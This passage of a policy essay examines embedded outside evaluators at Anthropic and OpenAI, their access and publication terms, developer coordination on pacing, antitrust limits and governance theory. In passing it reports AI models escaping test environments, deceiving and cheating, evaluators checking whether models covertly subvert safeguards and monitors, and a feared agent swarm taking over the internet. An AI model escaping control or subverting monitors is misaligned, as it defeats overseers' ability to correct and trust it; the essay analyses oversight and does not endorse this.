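3. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and access in public and speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may redact only to protect a few critical interests, and only for a limited time.
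4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one to one.

The letter was a negotiating position as much as a standard, since several signatories work for organisations that were hoping to be let in.

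### Anthropic's terms for METR and SecureBio

Both companies first asked for more control than the letter allows. Reuters reported that as late as October 5 they were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets and evaluators might carry information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That bar would have removed much of the benefit Apollo sees in pooling expertise. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

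The companies had some reason to worry about leaks. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

On October 15 Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The six still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

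The clause on architecture falls short of the open letter, whose signatories accepted an exception for other people's data but not for the developer's own designs. The clause could matter for safety if new designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, as the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had warned. METR could perhaps detect such an effect at Anthropic by testing a model, but it could not inspect the design that caused it.

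Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can still require redactions within narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the removed material, so readers can learn when the two disagree.

An earlier project suggests how much redaction can limit what the public can check. Between August 12 and October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was improving its models' capabilities at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR admitted the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating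 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that the missing details could give others a roadmap for going faster. He also described the project as separate from the embedded arrangement, so the narrower categories may not have applied to it.

Despite the redactions, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz quoted her remark in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An employee could have raised the same point internally, but would have found it much harder to raise in public.

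METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Those in the middle tier get less access but may also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. Until then, if no critical review from SecureBio appears, outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing wrong or did not get permission to publish.

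The small number of evaluators is another limit. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow processes established over decades. He expected the six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with it. Krell still preferred the arrangement to none, and suggested that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable.

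### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, 2026. It promised them some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training). Each organisation has its own task, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and other reports describe:

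- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own tests may have missed. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitors, but the scope of that work was still under discussion.
- Transluce, a non-profit research group, will check whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results when it decides on a release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).
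- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

METR has the most freedom of the four. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR decides what to investigate within it and how. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The arrangement is closer to consulting than to auditing, and Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looked a lot like contract work.

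Apollo published its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will spend four months within OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will write one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods agreed by both sides. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has committed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, but it decides which reason applies.

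Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so because it dislikes a finding. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

Under the strictest clause, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that somebody had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If the logs fell outside the agreed models and periods, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment, but not what the engineer had said.

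The rule exists for a fair reason, since employees can be mistaken and an unchecked remark could unfairly harm the company. But staff are most useful to an auditor when they know something the records do not contain, and in those cases the rule lets the company under examination decide whether the information is published.

### Altman's pledge

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the November terms fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI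 has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz was more favourable, as he thought OpenAI had picked credible partners for valuable work that nobody had forced it to allow. He hoped it would build on the pilot to provide the access Altman had promised.

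OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request a company statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true of the technical material, but the critics' complaint is mainly about access to people, and a procedure for asking the company's permission does not resolve it.

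### Money, jobs and other ties

Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, although it said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic's.

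The signatories of the open letter ruled out payment that depends on the findings, but not all payment by the developer. Their objection to assessors having other significant commercial business with the developer is a bigger obstacle for Accenture. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) worried chiefly about small assessors that cannot afford to lose a client, and cited studies of financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings towards management. Accenture can survive without Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could put the rest of its business with Anthropic at risk, whereas a non-profit evaluator has no such business to lose.

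METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and it says none of its funding comes from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

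In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) extends this criticism to most of the field. He traces connections in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all of them. He asks how the public would regard a similar arrangement among oil companies. His evidence concerns appearances and incentives, and he does not identify an assessment that these ties distorted. Appearances still matter, because an audit is supposed to let strangers trust a developer.

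He also found gaps in AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluation that the AI Evaluator Forum promotes. The standard covers whether an evaluator's staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they left recently or are discussing a job. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, where the form recorded "No" for simultaneous employment although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

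Goodfire has ties to two rivals. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but does not prohibit such stakes.

Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. At present, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate separate terms with each.

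### The terms side by side

Reuters, AFP and NPR did not report who may end any of these arrangements, so the table gives the planned length where the parties have announced one.

| Arrangement | Access | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Planned length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, close to employee level; no model architecture | METR | METR | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Not announced |
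| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow, for one chapter of a risk report | Not announced | Anthropic's lowest tier allows only narrow investigations | SecureBio, if Anthropic approves | One review, then reconsidered |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Details still open in October | Anthropic | Details still open in October | Details still open in October | Investment planned over five years |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff; agreed models, periods and employees | Not announced | Both, by agreement | Apollo, after redactions and under the attestation rule | Four months |
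| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one training run | METR takes no fee | METR, within the agreed run | METR, after redactions | Not announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Safety evaluations after training | Not announced | Agreed topic | Transluce, after redactions | Second stage in 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Not announced | Mainly OpenAI's needs | Goodfire, but the work is mainly for OpenAI | Not announced |

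METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2 on the four-level scale, since it covers the company's practices and incidents and relies less on what executives choose to hand over. Apollo's pilot examines training more closely than most outside tests have, but it covers only agreed claims and periods, which keeps it nearer to AAL-1.

Whatever a contract's terms on early termination, a developer can decline to invite an evaluator back, and few laws yet require it to have one. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood were unusually frank about this after the Hugging Face investigation. They changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from OpenAI's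 redactions, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Banning developers from vetoing reports does not remove that pressure, but a contract long enough to outlast an unfavourable report would reduce it.

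## The case for coordination between developers

The main argument for coordination between developers is that the public is exposed to risks from all of them, while an auditor examines only one at a time. If one developer holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one a month later, the careful company loses customers and the public is hardly any safer. Coordination could also let companies learn from each other's accidents, since each sees only its own.

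*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why good intentions are not enough to make developers pause. Each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead also cites a 2026 essay in which Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would change who was in front and do little else. Anthropic added that it expected to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same.

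OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that one company can stop alone for a week or two while it repairs its safeguards. A slowdown long enough for safety research to catch up would cost far more. Senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in a July statement quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

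The argument about accidents has better evidence. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A private channel between Anthropic and OpenAI would not have helped in the spring, because Anthropic had not noticed its first case and OpenAI's early signs had not reached the leaders who needed them. In July, a public announcement was enough to make Anthropic review its records. Developers need a private channel mainly for findings that would help attackers, such as a way past one company's safeguards that also works on a rival's model.

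### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) added a plan to these arguments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must slow how quickly they improve their models' capabilities, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked every frontier company to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

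Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, does not mean stopping. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.
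3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei did not insist on the order, but the second step depends on the first. A company cannot see whether its rival has slowed down, so the rival could break a promise to slow down with little consequence unless somebody inside it can check. Embedded evaluators could make such a promise credible.

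*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists several things the second step could cover, including the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. In the firm's example of an agreed checkpoint, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would need specified safety certifications before taking it further.

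Amodei conceded that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That forecast holds only if companies spend the time on safety.

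Supporters of slowing down have not agreed on what it would involve. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026), a policy writer who expects governments to attempt pacing soon, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to enforce it. He warns that unless this is resolved, policymakers will rush into a flawed version. Fist and Khan are more cautious in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They want the United States to prepare now, with measures that do little harm if the risks prove exaggerated, and to leave open whether to slow down.

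Amodei does not rely on voluntary agreement alone. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, quotes his September essay, in which he calls regulation the most effective method because it covers companies that refuse to cooperate. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from building its own successors without people, and would govern the pace of frontier development more generally.

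The November essay also describes how one company can influence others without any agreement. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". It probably works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy cheaply. Anthropic's September promise of embedded evaluators and OpenAI's narrower agreements in November fit this pattern. Recruitment seems less likely to make a rival delay a model worth billions of dollars.

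### Who would run the network

Any lasting coordination needs somebody to organise it. Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis, two organisation scholars, described three ways of doing so in *Modes of Network Governance* (2008):

- The members run the network jointly, through meetings or informal contact, with no separate staff.
- One lead member takes the main decisions and handles the administration for everybody.
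- The members set up a separate administrative body whose job is to manage the network.

In their account, the best choice depends on how widely the members trust one another, how many there are, how far they agree on goals, and how much skill the joint work requires. Joint control suits a small group with widespread trust and shared goals. A lead member can coordinate a group when trust and agreement are weaker. A separate body suits a larger network, or one whose joint work requires specialists.

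There are few frontier developers, which favours joint control. Elon Musk suggested something like this when he proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release. But each company would have to hand an unreleased product to a competitor, and the companies do not trust one another enough for that. There is also no obvious company to lead the group. Amodei's race to the top gives a leading company influence over the others but no authority to manage their common affairs, and rivals would be unlikely to grant it.

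The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the third type. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it jointly in July 2023, in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, to advance safety research, identify good practice and build a public library of solutions. The Forum soon acquired an executive director and handles administration as a separate body, but the member companies still make decisions together through its board. It can bring the members' specialists together, but it is poorly placed to make a member do anything. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that in July 2026 Musk's xAI, which later reports call SpaceXAI, was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum.

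Provan and Kenis also observed that a network needs legitimacy both with its members and with outsiders, and that the two can conflict. Developers will find it easier to trust a body they control, but that control gives everyone else a reason to doubt it. The Forum can still work if outsiders doubt it, because it mostly helps its members exchange knowledge, but a body that certifies safety needs outsiders to trust it.

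### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by developers and backed by the US government. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms under government supervision. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for deception and for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and independent experts would hold a majority on its board. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Within a day the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal. Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

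On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order that would have provided it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

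The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could address one complaint about current audits, that each developer picks its own evaluators and negotiates its own terms. But the audited companies would also run the Authority, and so would control who is certified to audit them.

The Authority appears not to have launched. The Information's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that the name was tentative and that the companies hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies were still considering candidates for chief executive in late September, and there seem to have been no reports of a launch by early December.

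The Authority's enforcement powers are also unknown. FINRA can enforce its rules because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it and a government agency supervises it. As far as outsiders know, a developer that disliked a ruling from the Authority could resign and keep selling its models. Without some penalty, the Authority would be closer to a better-staffed Frontier Model Forum than to a self-regulatory organisation.

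### What competition law allows

American competition law limits coordination between developers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

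Exchanges of technical facts about threats carry the least risk under competition law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce that law, stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause concern. An analysis on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, suggests that similar reasoning could cover model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques. Discussions about model capabilities, release dates, investment in training and conditions for deployment carry more risk because companies compete on these. The analysis also puts technical standards in the riskier group, so even the Authority's ordinary work would need care.

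An agreement on pace is different because it is, in form, a promise among competitors to produce less or later. The Supreme Court has treated limits on output much like price fixing, and a safety motive may not help. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead sees some room to argue that frontier AI is different, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that argument against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

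Much depends on the design. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and others pause similar models. Together with the 2014 statement, the comparison gives roughly this ranking:

| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threat sharing | Companies exchange technical facts about attacks and flaws | Low |
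| Separate pauses | Each company decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Common auditor | Each company signs its own contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate; one company's failed test can hold back another's product |
| Formal pausing agreement | Companies promise one another to stop when a model fails | High; a court may refuse to consider safety at all |
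| Legal duty to stop | Congress sets the thresholds | Largely disappears, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy |

Commitments, notice to rivals, verification and penalties for defectors would make a private pause hold, but as Felstead points out, they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. The loose, unwritten understandings that Powell found in networks leave less evidence, but they give a company little assurance that its rivals have stopped.

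Existing statutes partly protect coordination between developers from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to organisations that develop standards, and it limits damages for those that notify the government. It does not protect agreements that restrict members' sales of their own products, or generally those that limit their separate research, so it would suit a joint safety laboratory much better than a slowdown. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted the exchange of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. Congress gave that act an expiry date, and its exemption never covered agreements on the speed of development.

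Amodei asked the government to mediate between developers or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

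Four current and former officials responded within about a week of the essay, and none supported an exemption:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading companies would use both to keep others out.
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought that existing law left room for safety work and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. He alluded to the 2014 statement, and his department was reportedly considering new guidance.
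- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that current law already deals with dangerous and defective products and has no exemption for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, who once led the Antitrust Division, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating. Legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption, in his view, because the law does not prohibit it.

These positions overlap more than the quarrel suggests. Woodward and Kanter both accept cooperation on safety, and Amodei did not need a waiver for the simplest kind. Whether developers may agree on the pace of development remains unsettled, and none of the four offered to leave such an agreement unchallenged. Private plaintiffs could sue over one even if the government did not.

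On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini brought a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. The complaint, summarised in The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), cites Amodei's call for coordinated pacing and his rivals' public endorsements as evidence of an unlawful agreement. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but they claim that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. An essay and some favourable replies are thin evidence of a binding pact, but the suit may still make executives more careful about what they say to one another.

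Competition specialists largely sided with the officials. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of experts, most of whom opposed an exemption and wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that the 1978 engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. Several recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such a letter could help the Authority begin work. It would not bind private plaintiffs, although a court might find it persuasive.

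### Planning a joint response

Developers could coordinate on responding to accidents as well as preventing them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies concentrate on prevention and neglect planning a joint response in case it fails. Their frameworks specify when a company must test a model or hold it back, but provide much less guidance on what to do if a model copies itself out of its developer's control or a cyberattack disables the safety systems of biology laboratories. In such a crisis, the companies, cloud providers and governments involved might be discussing their options for the first time.

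Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. If a company prepares well for emergencies, the benefits spread across society, while the company bears the burden of slower development, staff on standby and narrower releases. Each firm can hope to benefit from the others' preparations. Firms also prefer vague plans, because a published trigger reduces their freedom and weakens their position with regulators and competitors. A badly chosen trigger can also cause false alarms, which create pressure to relax the standard.

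Uncertainty makes coordination harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapse when players do not know where the danger point lies, even among those who want to cooperate. Frontier developers disagree about where the danger point is and cannot tell what their rivals would do on reaching it. The experiments involve small groups and modest stakes, so they are better evidence that uncertainty can undermine cooperation than for any prediction about AI companies.

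Mengesha's proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would describe a set of possible emergencies, and each developer, cloud provider, infrastructure operator and government agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plan were met. Mengesha borrows from international health rules, which require countries to report outbreaks within a fixed time, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents.

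The registry is less demanding than pacing, because developers can disclose their plans without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. It could still conflict with competition law. If a company states that it would withhold a product under certain conditions, rivals who read the filing might learn its commercial intentions. Letting only the public authority see the full plans would reduce that risk, but would remove some of the reassurance the filings are meant to give.

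### Whether coordination protects the leaders

Ferguson's remark about moats expresses the most common suspicion of these proposals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for an exemption as a ruse. The American Conservative predicts a cartel whose rules would be too burdensome for all but rich, established companies, and expects open-source models to be among the losers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

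Amodei's own text partly supports the critics. He presents coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which for a leading company means keeping its lead.

One reply is that the rules can leave small firms out. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems and apply the tests only to models at the frontier. That protects a new company until it becomes a serious competitor, when it would have to meet standards that its established rivals helped to write. He would also cover open and foreign models, but he did not explain how an American body could compel Chinese developers to submit theirs.

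The effect on competition also depends on what the companies agree to limit. If they capped only the most advanced work, the leader would give up the most and those behind could catch up. An equal cap on computing power would tend to preserve the existing order. Expensive certification would favour the companies that could best afford it, whether or not they were ahead. The accusation of cartel-building therefore fits some versions of the second step much better than others, and Amodei has not yet had to choose among them.

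Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects the premise, arguing that developers already have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace. The escapes that Meta and its three rivals confirmed in September count against this, since the same incentives were in place when they happened, but they do not prove that a cartel would have done better. A common auditor and a board with an independent majority would at least give some of the decisions to people who gain nothing from the leaders staying ahead, if the companies are willing to give up that control.

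## The case for a mix: what hybrid and plural governance theory says

A common auditor that signs a separate contract with every developer already combines contracts with a form of coordination. Scholars have studied such combinations for decades, mostly in manufacturing, construction and restaurant chains, and they expect some to work better than a single mechanism for two main reasons. First, a hybrid can cost less to run than either a simple contract or a merger. Second, a company that uses different mechanisms side by side for the same job, known as a plural form, can use each to check and improve the others.

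### Why a hybrid can be the cheapest form

Williamson (1991), in *Strategizing, Economizing, and Economic Organization*, expressed the argument for hybrids as three cost curves. He used k for asset specificity. M(k) is the cost of governing a transaction through the market, meaning a simple contract that either side can walk away from. X(k) is the cost of a hybrid and H(k) the cost of a hierarchy. He assumed that

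M(0) < X(0) < H(0) and M′ > X′ > H′ > 0.

The inequalities on the left concern a transaction that needs no specialised investment. The market is cheapest there, because a hierarchy pays for administration and loses the market's strong incentives without gaining anything in return. On the right, M′, X′ and H′ are the rates at which the costs rise with k. All three costs rise as the two sides come to depend on each other, but the market's cost rises fastest.

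The rates differ because changing circumstances call for two kinds of adjustment. The economist Friedrich Hayek emphasised adjustments that people make on their own in response to prices, such as a builder switching to a cheaper brick. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management, emphasised adjustments that people have to make together, such as a factory and its only parts supplier changing a design. Markets are better at independent adjustment and hierarchies are better at joint adjustment, and the latter matters more as k rises. Hybrids do both moderately well.

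Some invented numbers make the result easier to see. Let the market cost 1 + 4k, the hybrid 3 + 2k and the hierarchy 7 + k:

| k | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Market |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | Market and hybrid tie |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 9 | Hybrid |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 10 | Hybrid |
| 4 | 17 | 11 | 11 | Hybrid and hierarchy tie |
| 5 | 21 | 13 | 12 | Hierarchy |

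The market and the hybrid cost the same when 1 + 4k = 3 + 2k, which gives k = 1. The hybrid and the hierarchy cost the same when 3 + 2k = 7 + k, which gives k = 4. The hybrid is cheapest when k is between 1 and 4.

The hybrid is the cheapest option at middle values of k only if its starting cost is low enough. If that cost were 5 instead of 3, the hybrid would tie with the other two at k = 2, where all three would cost 9, and at least one of the others would be cheaper everywhere else. Williamson noted this condition in a footnote. Nobody appears to have estimated such curves for AI audits, so the model gives a reason to look for a good hybrid in the middle range but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

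Even without estimates of its value, k helps to sort safety work. Running a standard test on a released model requires little knowledge of the company that built it, so a developer can hire almost any competent tester. Judging a company's risk report may take months of learning about its systems, so this work suits a lasting relationship such as embedded evaluation. Monitoring every step of a training run depends on software built around one company's machines, so the developer will usually do it itself.

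Williamson thought companies should try the market first, then long-term contracts and other hybrids, and use hierarchy only if those fail. Frontier developers mostly began with in-house testing and brought in outsiders later. That may be a mistake by his standard, but he also accepted business strategy scholar David Teece's argument that companies sometimes keep work in-house to stop valuable know-how from leaking.

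Leakage is harder to deter when the party that could leak has little to lose if the relationship ends. A franchisee who has sunk money into a restaurant fears losing the franchise, but a company that licenses a technique has little to fear from losing the licence once it has learned the technique. Williamson therefore expected the licensor to need some other penalty. An evaluator who has studied a model's architecture would also keep that knowledge after the agreement ended, which may help explain why Anthropic kept architecture out of its agreement with METR.

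Williamson expected companies to routinely miss the cheapest form of governance, because organisation is complicated and people's judgement is limited. A developer's choice of arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement suits the work.

### How uncertainty can squeeze out hybrids

Frontier AI produces many surprises, and Williamson argued in *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991) that frequent disturbances make every form of governance work less well but harm hybrids most. The partners in a hybrid have to agree on each adjustment, which takes time, and another disturbance may arrive before they have dealt with the last one. Each adjustment also gives either side a chance to reopen the bargain.

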